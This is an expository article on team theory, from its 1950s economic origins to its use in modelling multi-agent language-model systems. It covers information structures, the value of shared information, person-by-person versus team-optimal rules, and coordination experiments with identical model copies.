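# Team theory as a model of AI systems with several components

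## What team theory is, and which AI systems it might describe

Team theory is the mathematical study of decision makers who share one goal but hold different information. The members of a team might be the booking offices of an airline, or the generators on a power grid, each with only local measurements. Researchers use the theory to work out how each member should act on its information and what information each should receive. Economists founded it in the 1950s and control engineers developed it further. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI systems in which several language models, or several calls to one model, work on a task together.

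### Origins

The economist Jacob Marschak announced the programme in a short article, *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). He drew on the economic theory of the firm, statistical decision theory, game theory and the theory of communication, and credited the US Office of Naval Research with encouraging such work. He intended the team as an especially simple kind of organization to study before harder ones.

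The economist Kenneth Arrow (1982) points out in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* that economists had long defended decentralized decisions on the ground that moving information uses resources. Yet their models still arrived at the allocation that full information would give, as if moving information used almost none. Marschak's theory instead took a limited amount of communication as given and looked for the best decisions within that limit.

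Much of the mathematics came from Roy Radner. Radner and Marschak's *Team Decision Problems* appeared as a discussion paper in 1955 and in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1962. Their book, *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), defines a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2011). Ho and Chu's *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* (1972) extended the theory to control engineering, where members often act one after another.

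Applications of team theory were slow to appear. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, found only two that people regularly cited, one on airline reservations and one on a sales organization. He suspected that computation was the reason. Finding the best rules for a team takes far more computation than finding the best plan for a central decision maker, so a designer would do this only where physical or institutional constraints prevent the decisions from being made centrally.

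Team theory lies between the theory of individual decisions and game theory. A team has several members who share one payoff, and its problems are hard because information is divided among them. With a single member, a team problem becomes an ordinary choice under uncertainty, and if the members have different payoffs, it becomes a game. According to a table in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), one decision maker who sees the whole situation can compute a best plan in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. So can several members who share a payoff and all see everything, if the size includes the number of their joint actions. Once each member sees only a part, the problem becomes complete for a class called NEXP, which means that no polynomial-time method can solve every case of it.

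### The elements of a team problem

Varaiya's survey gives the definitions compactly. Let *s* be the state of the world: everything that bears on the outcome and that no member controls. Each state has a probability *p*(*s*), and all members hold the same probabilities. Member *i* does not see *s* itself. It sees an observation *y*ᵢ = *η*ᵢ(*s*), where the function *η*ᵢ gives what that member would see in each possible state. The list *η* = (*η*₁, …, *η*ₙ) is the information structure, the full account of who observes what before deciding. A decision rule *δ*ᵢ assigns an action *d*ᵢ to every observation that member *i* might receive, and the team settles on it before the observation arrives. The common payoff *u*(*s*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) depends on the state and on everyone's actions. The team wants the rules that maximize its expected payoff:

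Σₛ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*s*, *δ*₁(*η*₁(*s*)), …, *δ*ₙ(*η*ₙ(*s*)))

A set of rules is team-optimal when no other set has a higher expected payoff. A designer can use the expected payoff of team-optimal rules, *V*(*η*), to judge how good the information structure is.

An example in Arrow's paper shows what a rule looks like. Several managers each hold a stock of one resource. A joint product needs equal amounts of all the resources, so output equals the smallest amount that any manager commits. Whatever a manager keeps back earns something in another, less valuable use. If everyone knew all the stocks, each manager would commit an amount equal to the smallest one. But each manager knows only its own stock. Arrow proves that, when the stocks vary independently, every manager should commit its whole stock up to a ceiling. The ceiling is the same for all of them, and the team works it out beforehand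 from the probabilities. When some stocks turn out small, part of what the others commit goes to waste. This waste results from the information structure, so better reasoning by the managers would not remove it.

In this example, no manager's action affects what another manager sees, so the team is static. In a dynamic team, earlier actions can change later observations. Nearly all language-model systems are dynamic, because their components read one another's output.

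In control theory, Ho and Chu treat a person who decides twice, with different information each time, as two team members. Mahajan and Yüksel's tutorial, *Team Decision Theory*, likewise gives each member a single action. By this convention, a language model that a program calls ten times is ten members. If each call has all the information that the earlier calls had, the ten are equivalent to one decision maker with perfect memory, and the theory of individual decisions is enough. If information is lost between calls because the program cuts or condenses the record, the system is a team in the full sense, even though it contains only one model.

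### Scaffolds, pipelines, orchestrators

A scaffold is the program around a language model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. In a coding assistant, for example, the scaffold shows the model a request and some files, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and repeats until the model stops. A pipeline is a chain of components in which each works on the output of the one before. For example, one call might extract figures from a long report, the next summarize them, and a third write a recommendation without seeing the report. In an orchestrator-worker system, one model divides a task, instructs other models and combines what they return.

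Real systems mix these forms. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys methods for training such systems and distinguishes six recurring patterns:

- a central orchestrator with sub-agents
- a planner, an executor and a critic, where the critic's verdict goes back into the loop
- a debate or committee, where several agents argue and another component decides
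- a parallel swarm of nearly identical agents whose results the system then merges
- a hierarchy, in which agents can start further agents below them
- a managed system, in which agents live inside a "harness" of tools, prompts and execution logic (a scaffold, in other words)

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are Zhang's examples of the managed kind. The patterns overlap, and products typically combine two or three.

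Zhang also notes that the number of agents can change during a run, which fits the classical models poorly. The company Moonshot trained the orchestrator in its Kimi K2.5 system to decide how many sub-agents to start, up to a reported 100. A theorist can keep the list of members fixed by including every worker that might start and letting the unused ones do nothing. This is valid, but it makes an already hard optimization much larger. Zhang instead lets the set of agents vary over time, and presents this as a bookkeeping device for the survey rather than a new theory of what is optimal.

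The theory otherwise corresponds fairly directly to the system. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) build a test environment for language-model agents on explicitly team-theoretic definitions, and the table below largely agrees with theirs. In the table, the context window is the text that a model can take in at one call.

| Element | Symbol | Part of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | *s* | The facts that decide which output is right: what the files contain, what the user needs, where the bug is |
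| Member | *i* | One call to a model, or a coded component that chooses an output |
| Observation | *y*ᵢ | The contents of the context window at that call: task text, documents, tool results, messages |
| Decision rule | *δ*ᵢ | The model's weights, its standing prompt and its sampling settings, taken together |
| Action | *d*ᵢ | An answer, a tool call, or a message to another component |
| Common payoff | *u* | The score of the final result, such as tests passed |
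| Shared prior beliefs | *p* | What the models expect, from training, before they read the case |
| Information structure | *η* | The routing of documents, tool results and messages to components |
| Communication structure | part of *η* | The rules on who may send messages, to whom, in what order and at what length |

A standing prompt that the designer wrote in advance is part of the decision rule. But an orchestrator also writes prompts for its workers during a run, based on what it has just read. For the worker, such a prompt is a message, and so part of its observation. This fits Ho and Chu's definition, which counts whatever a member remembers, observes or hears from others as that member's information. If a worker fails because its standing prompt was bad, the remedy is a better rule, but if the orchestrator left out a fact, the remedy may be to change the routing.

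### Sensors as team members

Researchers were treating the parts of a machine as a team long before language models existed. *Information and Multi-Sensor Coordination* (Hager and Durrant-Whyte, 1986) models a robot's sensors as team members, each with its own information structure and decision function. Each sensor's action is an estimate of the state of the environment, and an "executive" combines the estimates. One example pairs a stereo camera, which locates objects well overall but misses horizontal features, with a touch sensor on the gripper that is good at finding those features.

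They departed from Marschak and Radner on one point, by allowing sensors to remain in disagreement. The executive merged two readings only if the distance between them was small relative to their uncertainty, and otherwise kept them separate. They also simulated teams of robots that chased evaders across a field with obstacles. When every pursuer followed the executive's choice of target regardless of the risk, some were lost. When pursuers could weigh the executive's incentive against their own incentive to avoid obstacles, some broke off to steer clear while the others continued the chase.

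The obstacles did not strictly require disagreement. An obstacle that only one robot can see is private information, and a decision rule in Marschak and Radner's sense can make a robot swerve when it sees one, provided that the team's payoff counts the loss of a robot. Hager and Durrant-Whyte acknowledged that their methods "could easily be developed without recourse to the concepts of team and information structure". They kept the concepts because these made the interactions easy to explain and because they expected them to be more useful in complex systems. The same doubt applies to much of the current work on language models, where the vocabulary of team theory can fit a system well without adding to what an engineer would have found anyway.

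### Four demanding assumptions

The theory's results depend on conditions that few real organizations meet. The defining condition of a team is that all members want the same thing. This is stronger than general cooperativeness, because no member may have any private payoff. Whether the components of an AI system meet this condition has to be tested by experiment, even if one company built them all.

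Members must also start from the same beliefs. Varaiya calls the common probability distribution "crucial for the theory" and notes that problems arising from differing expectations cannot be formulated within it. Copies of one model with the same prompt come close to sharing beliefs. Models from different developers may start from different beliefs, as may two copies whose prompts lead them to expect different things.

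Team theory also assumes that the team chooses its rules jointly and in advance. In Ho and Chu's analysis, a later member who knows what an earlier one saw can work out exactly what the earlier one did, because the team agreed on the rule beforehand. Designers of AI systems do write the components' prompts together, but the prompts are only a small part of each rule. The rest is in the weights, which are usually trained without regard to the particular components a model will work with. A designer also couldn't simply compute the best joint rules. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard even for static teams, which means that no efficient method for solving it is known. Park and colleagues say that the first idealization they drop is the assumption that someone can solve this problem.

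Finally, members are assumed to reason without effort or error. Each one draws every correct conclusion from its observation, however long or badly organized that observation is. The classical theory did limit communication, as Arrow stresses, but it ignored the effort of reading and thinking. Radner (2000), in *Costly and Bounded Rationality in Individual and Team Decision-Making*, distinguishes two ways to relax this assumption: adding the time and effort of thinking to the standard model, or departing from the model more radically to account for limits that it can't accommodate. People fall short of the ideal. In a study reported in *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, sixty business and government executives recommended an information system for an imaginary sugar plantation, and ten percent of them chose the solution that is optimal under team theory.

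### Predicting a failure and redescribing it

The vocabulary of observations, rules and payoffs fits almost any decision, so after a system has gone wrong, someone can nearly always redescribe the failure as a component lacking information or following a poor rule. Predicting a failure, however, requires working out which of two arrangements will do worse, and why, from a description of what each component observes and what counts as success. In the symbols above, this means concluding that *V*(*η*) is lower than *V*(*η*′) before anyone runs the comparison.

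Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave two copies of a model different parts of a puzzle, neither sufficient alone, and let them exchange messages. Across 11 models and 32 tasks, they compared the pair's score with that of one copy that had the whole puzzle. By a theorem of team theory, the best possible single decision maker with all the information cannot do worse than the pair, because it can imitate anything the pair might do. This suggests that the pair should score lower, and it did in the great majority of cases. The few exceptions do not refute the theorem, because the experiment used an actual model rather than the best possible decision maker.

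The theorem does not give the size of the loss or the reasons for it. To investigate these, Sun and colleagues clustered 700 descriptions of failed conversations into 16 themes and arranged the themes in four stages: the agents assert things that neither was told, do not ask each other questions, do not put the two parts together, and accept an answer without checking it. These stages redescribe the failures rather than explain them, and they draw more on research on human conversation than on team theory. They did lead to a test, in which a prompt with one added instruction for each stage closed a substantial part of the gap.

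Sun and colleagues also prove that the loss is positive exactly when a certain inequality fails in cooperative game theory, a neighbouring field that studies what groups can achieve together. This equivalence restates the loss in other terms, so no experiment could refute it.

Other claims of team theory could well be wrong about AI systems. One is that extra information never lowers the best payoff a team can reach, since members can ignore it. If a language-model system does worse after its components receive more true and relevant text, they are not using the best rules for what they see. The drop in score does not show whether the designer chose the rules badly or the models cannot handle longer input.

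## Who knows what, and what that knowledge is worth

The value of information in a team is the rise in the best attainable expected payoff, *V*(*η*′) − *V*(*η*), when the information structure improves from *η* to *η*′. The team uses its best rules in both cases. This condition matters because the same facts can be worth a lot or nothing depending on the rules. A two-worker problem small enough to solve by hand shows this.

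### Two workers who must fit and match

Two workers each choose a number, *a*₁ and *a*₂. Each number should fit a local requirement, *x*₁ for worker 1 and *x*₂ for worker 2, and the two numbers should also match. The team's loss is

(*a*₁ − *x*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *x*₂)² + *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)²

where *k* is the cost of a mismatch relative to a bad fit. The requirements vary independently, with mean 0 and variance 1. A loss is a payoff with the sign reversed, so the team wants it small. Let *k* = 1 to begin with.

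If neither worker sees anything, each has to pick a fixed number, and the best choice is 0. The two numbers match, but the expected squared error between each number and its requirement is 1, so the expected loss is 2.

If each worker now sees its own requirement and follows it, so that *a*₁ = *x*₁ and *a*₂ = *x*₂, the fit is perfect. But the mismatch *x*₁ − *x*₂ has variance 2, so the loss is 2 again, and perfect local information has no value here when each worker uses it without regard to the other.

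The workers can do better with the same observations. To worker 1, the other's number is a random quantity with some mean *m*₂ that does not depend on *x*₁. Setting the derivative of worker 1's expected loss to zero gives

(*a*₁ − *x*₁) + *k*(*a*₁ − *m*₂) = 0, so *a*₁ = (*x*₁ + *k m*₂)/(1 + *k*)

and worker 2's equation has the same form. Averaging both equations shows that the two means must be 0. Each worker should therefore choose *x*/(1 + *k*), which is *x*/2 at *k* = 1. The misfit now costs ½ and the mismatch ½, for a total of 1. The loss is convex, and by a theorem of Radner's this means that no other pair of rules does better. Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, gives the corresponding condition for any number of members with quadratic payoffs: a weighted sum of a member's own action and the actions it expects from the others must equal its expected requirement.

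Now suppose worker 1 tells worker 2 the value of *x*₁ before they act. Worker 2 can then work out *a*₁, and its best reply is the average of *x*₂ and *a*₁, which makes its misfit and the mismatch add up to (*a*₁ − *x*₂)²/2. Worker 1 therefore minimizes (*a*₁ − *x*₁)² + (*a*₁² + 1)/2, which gives *a*₁ = 2*x*₁/3 and an expected loss of 5/6. Worker 1's best rule has changed even though it has learned nothing, because worker 2 will now adjust to *a*₁, so worker 1 can stay closer to its own requirement. If worker 1 kept to *x*₁/2, the loss would be 7/8, and the team would miss a quarter of the message's value.

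With full sharing, both workers know both requirements. Each weights its own requirement by two thirds and the other's by one third, and the loss falls to 2/3. It can't fall to zero because the requirements conflict.

| What the workers see | Rules | Expected loss at *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *a*₁ = *a*₂ = 0 | 2 |
| Each its own requirement | *a*₁ = *x*₁, *a*₂ = *x*₂ | 2 |
| Each its own requirement | *a*₁ = *x*₁/2, *a*₂ = *x*₂/2 | 1 |
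| The same, and worker 2 also learns *x*₁ | *a*₁ = 2*x*₁/3, *a*₂ = *x*₂/2 + *x*₁/3 | 5/6 |
| Both requirements | *a*₁ = (2*x*₁ + *x*₂)/3, *a*₂ = (*x*₁ + 2*x*₂)/3 | 2/3 |

For a general *k*, the same steps give a loss of 2*k*/(1 + *k*) with the best rules on private observations and 2*k*/(1 + 2*k*) with full sharing. The value of full sharing is the difference:

2*k*/(1 + *k*) − 2*k*/(1 + 2*k*) = 2*k*²/((1 + *k*)(1 + 2*k*))

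Dividing top and bottom by *k*² turns this into 2/((1 + 1/*k*)(2 + 1/*k*)). Both brackets shrink as *k* grows, so the value of sharing rises with the need to match. It is about 0.015 at *k* = 0.1, 1/3 at *k* = 1 and 0.87 at *k* = 10, and it approaches 1 as *k* grows further. A one-way message is worth exactly half as much for every *k*.

The private observations, by contrast, lose value as *k* grows. Compared with seeing nothing, they are worth 2/(1 + *k*), which is 1.8 at *k* = 0.1 and 0.18 at *k* = 10. Ignoring the resources that messages use, a designer should improve each worker's own observations when fit matters most, and the channel between the workers when matching matters most.

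Large firms face the same tension, because their divisions must suit local conditions and also fit together. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek study this tension with self-interested managers, so their firm is not a team. In their model, when coordination matters more, the divisions communicate better with each other but worse with headquarters. Leaving decisions to the divisions can therefore work better than giving them to headquarters, even when coordination is extremely important.

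### Two sides of an interface

Suppose one coding agent writes a server that sends customer records, and another writes the page that displays them. The record format that suits the database is *x*₁, the format that suits the page is *x*₂, and the formats the two agents write for are *a*₁ and *a*₂. An awkward format requires a little extra code, while a mismatch stops the program, so *k* is large. If each agent uses the format that suits its own side, the loss is 2*k*. For any *k* above 1, this is worse than if both had ignored their local requirements and used a default.

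Unlike with numbers, an agent choosing a format can't compromise between a list and a dictionary (a table of items looked up by key). Suppose each agent is equally likely to prefer either one, with a penalty of 1 for going against its preference and a penalty of *m* for a mismatch. If both follow their preferences, they clash half the time, for an average penalty of *m*/2. If both always use lists, the average penalty is 1, so a fixed convention does better than acting on local knowledge when *m* exceeds 2. A single message, in which one agent states its choice and the other adopts it, lowers the average penalty to ½, and full sharing lowers it no further.

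Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, set up almost this situation with 51 programming tasks. Each task was to write a Python class, which is a set of data and the functions that work on it. Two agents built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote some of the functions, without exchanging messages. One was instructed to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, and neither saw the constructor, the code that sets up the shared data. A program then joined the parts and ran the tests. With full documentation, the pairs passed 58 percent of the tests and a single agent passed 89 percent. With only the functions' signatures, the pairs passed 25 percent and a single agent passed 56 percent.

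The single agent could see the constructor, so a further experiment on 50 tasks varied access to it separately. Averaged over all levels of documentation, seeing the constructor raised the single agent's score from 61 to 72 percent and the pairs' from 41 to 57. It helped the pairs somewhat more because they had something to match, but even then they trailed the single agent by 16 points. Chacón Sartori attributes this gap to the difficulty of coordination rather than to missing information, and denies that his opposed instructions explain it. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the pairs kept those instructions and the single agent never had one. Part of the gap may be due to a poor rule, much like *a* = *x* in the example.

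A poor rule can also waste a good channel. The pairs in Sun and colleagues' puzzles could exchange up to 50 messages, easily enough to copy out both halves of the puzzle. Ideal members would have done this and lost nothing from the division. The four added instructions recovered about 38 percent of the actual pairs' loss (95 percent confidence interval 24 to 52), although each member started with the same information as before. This is the same kind of gain as the fall from 2 to 1 in the two-worker example, where the rules improve but the observations stay the same.

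### Better information and new rules

Better information cannot hurt a team that chooses its rules again to suit it. Suppose that under the information structure *η*′, every member can recover whatever it would have seen under *η*. Every rule available under *η* is then also available under *η*′, so the team can do at least as well, and *V*(*η*′) ≥ *V*(*η*). *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) also compares information structures through the sets of rules they allow, for a team that faces an opposing team.

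Mahajan and Yüksel use the result to look for solutions to team problems that are too hard to solve directly. They give the members extra information until the problem becomes solvable, then check whether the members can carry out the solution without the extra information. If they can, the solution is also optimal for the original problem.

The result does not rank every pair of information structures. Arrow points out that sometimes neither of two signals is more informative than the other. This is true of a message to worker 2 about *x*₁ and a message to worker 1 about *x*₂. The two messages are worth the same in the example, but the message about *x*₂ would be worth more if *x*₂ varied more than *x*₁.

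A team that keeps its old rules has no such protection. Suppose each worker always chooses the best estimate of their own requirement, and let *r* be the share of the requirement's variance that their sensors reveal. The misfit then adds 2(1 − *r*) to the loss and the mismatch adds 2*kr*, for a total of 2 + 2(*k* − 1)*r*. At *k* = 1, the loss is 2 whatever the quality of the sensors. At *k* = 3, it rises from 2 with useless sensors to 6 with perfect ones. Poor sensors keep both estimates near 0, so the workers' numbers stay close together. If the team changes its rule and divides each estimate by 1 + *k*, the loss at *k* = 3 instead falls from 2 to 1.5 as the sensors improve.

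An engineer who adds documents to an agent's context without changing the prompts or weights is giving new information to a team with old rules. Chacón Sartori's last experiment is a fairly clean example of this. On 53 tasks, a third agent had to merge two incompatible pieces of code, with or without a program's report listing the conflicts between them. The program worked only from the code, which the merging agent also had, so an ideal reader could have found everything in the report unaided, and the report would be worth nothing to that reader. With bare signatures, the merging agent scored 52.7 percent whether or not it had the report. With the full documentation, it scored 88.9 percent without the report and 82.3 percent with it. That drop could be chance on 53 tasks, but if it is real, the agent was not making the best use of what it saw. Without the report, the documentation raised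 the score by 36 points, probably because it let the agent rewrite the class much as a single author would.

The guarantee also depends on the common goal. Ui contrasts teams, in which more information is always better, with groups whose members have different goals. He discusses a model by the economists Morris and Shin in which each person wants their choice to be close to both an unknown quantity and everyone else's choices. Better private information always helps this group, but better public information can harm it. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) constructs a game between two teams in which more information leaves every decision maker on both teams worse off, even though nobody's action affects what anybody else observes.

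### Why the worth of a fact depends on what the others know

In the two-worker example, the worth of one worker's knowledge of *x*₁ depends on whether the other worker knows it too. At *k* = 1, telling worker 2 about *x*₁ is worth 1/6 if worker 1 has seen it. If worker 1 has not, its choice cannot vary with *x*₁, so worker 2 has nothing to adjust to and the message is worth nothing. Similarly, worker 1's seeing *x*₁ is worth 1/2 when worker 2 doesn't know it and 2/3 when worker 2 does.

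This matters to a designer choosing which links to add. *Information Structure Design in Team Decision Problems* (2017) treats that choice as an optimization over a finite set of possible changes, such as another sensor or a communication link. When costs are quadratic and the observations are linear with normally distributed noise, the best rules for each candidate come from a set of linear equations, so the comparison is easy to compute. But scoring the candidates one at a time can mislead, because a link that is useful only in combination with another change scores zero. For example, a link from worker 1 to worker 2 scores zero if worker 1 does not yet have its sensor.

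Information can also lose its value because others already have enough of it. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) consider enterprises that share a scarce resource. Each enterprise manager knows two numbers about their own production, and a resource manager knows the total supply. The resource manager announces a price, each enterprise manager replies with the quantity they would want at that price, and the resource manager divides the supply. Groves and Radner prove that, with quadratic production functions, also sending the resource manager both numbers from every enterprise would not increase expected output. The stated demand already combines the two numbers as needed to divide the supply, and each enterprise manager uses the remaining information in their own decisions.

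Whether members should have the same information or different information depends on how their actions interact. Suppose both workers in the example now have the same requirement *x*, which they can observe only with error. Let *x* and the errors be normally distributed with variance 1, and keep *k* = 1. If both workers see one common reading, each should choose half of it, and the loss is 1. If each sees a separate reading of the same quality, each should choose a third of it, and the loss is 4/3. The separate readings contain more information about *x* in total, but the workers cannot pool them, and the errors make their numbers differ. The economist Jacques Crémer showed in 1990 that common information is better exactly when the actions are complements, meaning that a higher action by one member makes a higher action by the other more worthwhile. Ui extends this result beyond teams. When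 only the total of the two actions matters, separate readings are better because their independent errors partly cancel.

An organization may have interactions of each kind. In *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005) retell a case from Marschak and Radner's book about a shipyard with one efficient dock and one older, costlier dock. Two managers in separate markets each receive a private offer for a ship and must accept or refuse it without knowing the other's price. A low offer can be worth accepting if the other manager refuses, but not if the other accepts, because one of the ships must then go to the costlier dock. Accepting one offer makes accepting the other less worthwhile, so the actions are substitutes.

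Arrow's managers also decide without knowing what the others hold. Each commits a private stock to a joint product, up to a common ceiling. If there are two managers, each stock is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a unit kept back earns a quarter as much as a unit of the joint product, Arrow's formula sets the ceiling at ½. The expected payoff is 0.25 if the managers commit nothing, 0.33 if they commit everything, and 0.35 if they use the ceiling. With full information it is 0.42, so full information is worth about 0.06 more than the ceiling.

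Arrow also considers a partial exchange, in which each manager sends a centre a rough signal of its stock. The centre revises its probabilities, works out a new ceiling and sends it back. The signals raise the expected payoff only because the managers then use the new ceiling instead of the old one.

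## Rules that are best together and rules that are best one at a time

The definition of an information structure's value assumes that the team uses its best rules, but doesn't specify how to find them. One procedure is to improve one member's rule at a time, keeping the others fixed, until no change to a single rule helps. A designer who adjusts one component's prompt at a time is using this procedure. Whether it finds the best rules depends on the payoff.

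A set of decision rules is team-optimal when it gives the team the highest possible expected payoff. It is person-by-person optimal when no member can raise that payoff by changing only its own rule. Every team-optimal set is also person-by-person optimal, because no change to the rules can improve on the highest possible payoff, but a person-by-person optimal set is not always team-optimal. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) uses "person-by-person optimal" as another name for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

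### When single changes are enough

Radner proved in 1962 that for one class of problems, person-by-person optimal rules are always team-optimal. The theorem has two main conditions:

- The team is static, so no member's action affects what another member observes.
- The actions are numbers, and the loss is a smooth, convex function of all the members' actions together. Convex means that the loss halfway between two sets of actions is never more than the average of their two losses.

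If the loss is strictly convex, there is only one such set of rules. The theorem also needs technical conditions that keep the expectations finite. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) reports that one of Radner's conditions was too restrictive for some applications and that Krainak and colleagues later relaxed it.

The reasoning behind the theorem takes three steps. First, in a static team the rules do not affect the observations. Averaging two sets of rules therefore just averages the actions in every state, and the expected loss is convex in the rules as well as in the actions. Second, take a person-by-person optimal set of rules *δ*\* and any other set *δ*. Because the loss *L* is smooth, its expected slope in the direction from *δ*\* to *δ* is the sum of the slopes for each member's change alone:

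Σᵢ E[ (∂*L*/∂*d*ᵢ) · (*δ*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ) − *δ*ᵢ\*(*y*ᵢ)) ]

Every term is zero, since otherwise member *i* could lower the loss by moving its rule slightly in that direction or the opposite one. Third, a convex function never falls below its tangent, so if the slope at *δ*\* is zero, *δ* cannot have a lower expected loss. This is why solving each worker's condition separately gave the best joint rules in the two-worker example.

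Smoothness matters as well as convexity. Suppose two workers should both choose the number 1 and should also match, with a loss of

(*a*₁ − 1)² + (*a*₂ − 1)² + 2(*a*₁ − *a*₂)²

If both start at 0, worker 1's best single change is to move to 1/3, and worker 2's best reply is then 5/9. Each change leaves a worker two thirds as far from 1 as its partner is, so after ten changes the last worker to move is within 0.02 of the target. Now replace the squares with absolute values:

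|*a*₁ − 1| + |*a*₂ − 1| + 2|*a*₁ − *a*₂|

This loss is still convex, but it has a sharp corner wherever the two numbers match. A worker that moves alone from 0 towards 1 improves its own fit but adds twice as much in mismatch. Both workers therefore stay at 0, with a loss of 2, although the loss would be 0 if both moved to 1.

The static condition matters too, because the expected loss can be non-convex in the rules when one member affects what another observes. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem where this happens even though the loss is quadratic. Language-model systems rarely meet either main condition, since most are dynamic and their components choose among texts rather than numbers.

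### Stuck on the old format

Suppose two components exchange records. The team earns 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one and 0 if they differ. When both use the old format, a component that switches alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. The old format is therefore person-by-person optimal, although the new one would earn twice as much.

The components can still get stuck on the old format if they choose at random. If component 2 uses the new format with probability *q*, component 1's expected payoff is 2*q* with the new format and 1 − *q* with the old one, so switching raises the expected payoff only when *q* is above 1/3. Moving both components gradually also lowers the expected payoff at first. If each uses the new format with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 2*p*² + (1 − *p*)², which falls from 1 at *p* = 0 to 2/3 at *p* = 1/3 and returns to 1 only at *p* = 2/3.

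The designer has to change both components at once or add an option to one of them. For example, once the component that reads records can accept both formats, the component that writes them can switch on its own without loss. The same problem arises with message codes, since a sender's new code is useless until the receiver adopts it.

### Identical copies

Many AI systems run several copies of one model with the same prompt, so the copies share a decision rule. Suppose two copies must take different files. If they follow one deterministic rule and see the same thing, they always fail because they take the same file. If each flips a coin to choose between two files, they succeed half the time. If one is labelled A and the other B, and the rule gives A the first file and B the second, they always succeed.

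If nothing distinguishes the copies, no choice of model, prompt or temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) can do better than the coin flips. Two copies that draw independently from the same probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*_K over *K* targets collide with probability Σ*p*ₖ², which is at least 1/*K*. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove this limit in *Theory of Scene* and extend it to more copies. With eight targets, two copies choose different targets in one step at most 7/8 of the time. Their chance of clearing all eight in four steps without a collision is at most about 27 percent.

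Coin flips help here only because the copies must share a rule. Yüksel and Saldi show that when the members of a static team may use different rules, external randomness does not improve on the best deterministic rules.

In Radner's convex problems, by contrast, interchangeable members can share a rule without increasing the expected loss. If they swap rules, the expected loss stays the same, so by convexity the average of their rules does at least as well. The file problem has no such average, because a copy can't take something halfway between two files. Identical copies should therefore be good at tasks that require them to act alike, but bad at dividing up work.

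In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a single round of a game without communicating. Each copy was told that the other was the same model. A score of 0 meant a Nash equilibrium, 1 the best joint outcome and −1 the worst. The hardest games for the 13 models were those in which both players gain by making different choices from each other. Several small open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 on these games but above 0 on games that reward making the same choice.

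OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the same games, which copies with identical inputs cannot do. Something must have distinguished its two copies, perhaps their roles as Player 1 and Player 2.

Labelling copies of a model helps only if they also have a rule for using the labels. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a Qwen model collect eight targets in ten steps without exchanging messages. In one setting, a copy could take a target only if the other chose a different one. At temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely output, the copies completed no episodes, whether they were unlabelled or labelled Leader and Follower. Both copies chose the same conspicuous target, collided, and then revised their choices in the same way.

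At a higher temperature, copies told to predict their partner's choice and respond to it completed 73 percent of the episodes that required different targets, against 41 percent for copies that simply reasoned about the scene. But when both copies had to choose the same target, the instruction lowered success from 97 to 87 percent. The predictions were over 90 percent accurate when the copies had to match, but only about 30 percent accurate when they had to choose differently. When a copy predicts its partner's choice from its own reasoning and then chooses something else, its partner does the same, so both predictions are wrong.

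Yuan and colleagues' own prompt supplies the missing rule. Each copy works out whether a target needs one copy or both, divides up the whole task, and takes the part its label indicates. Across three settings, including one that mixed both kinds of target, copies using this prompt succeeded in an average of 99.6 percent of episodes, compared with 71.1 percent when they predicted their partner.

### A group guessing game

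Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests larger groups. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. If all ten search the same way, their total is always a multiple of ten. Its total then swings between too high and too low, and the group succeeds only when the target is divisible by ten.

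If the agents were numbered, they could solve the game easily with a rule that used the numbers. They would all search the same way until they found a number *m* for which the total was too low when everyone guessed *m* and too high when everyone guessed *m* + 1. Agent 1 would then move up to *m* + 1, agent 2 would follow in the next round, and so on. The total would rise by one each round and reach the target within nine rounds.

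Riedl's prompts contained no such rule. The plain prompt told every agent to start from the midpoint of the remaining range. A second prompt added a persona, with details such as a name, a job and personality traits. A third added a persona and told agents to consider what others might guess and to complement them. Riedl ran 200 groups with each prompt. Personas made the agents' guesses differ more consistently, and the added instruction increased these differences and made the groups' behaviour more stable. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

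Riedl then repeated the comparison with four other models:

| Model | Plain prompt | Persona | Persona and reasoning about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Each figure comes from about 100 groups, so only the persona gains for Qwen3 and perhaps Gemini are much larger than chance could easily produce. Adding the instruction to reason about others to the personas gave no clear further gain, and three of the four models did worse with it.

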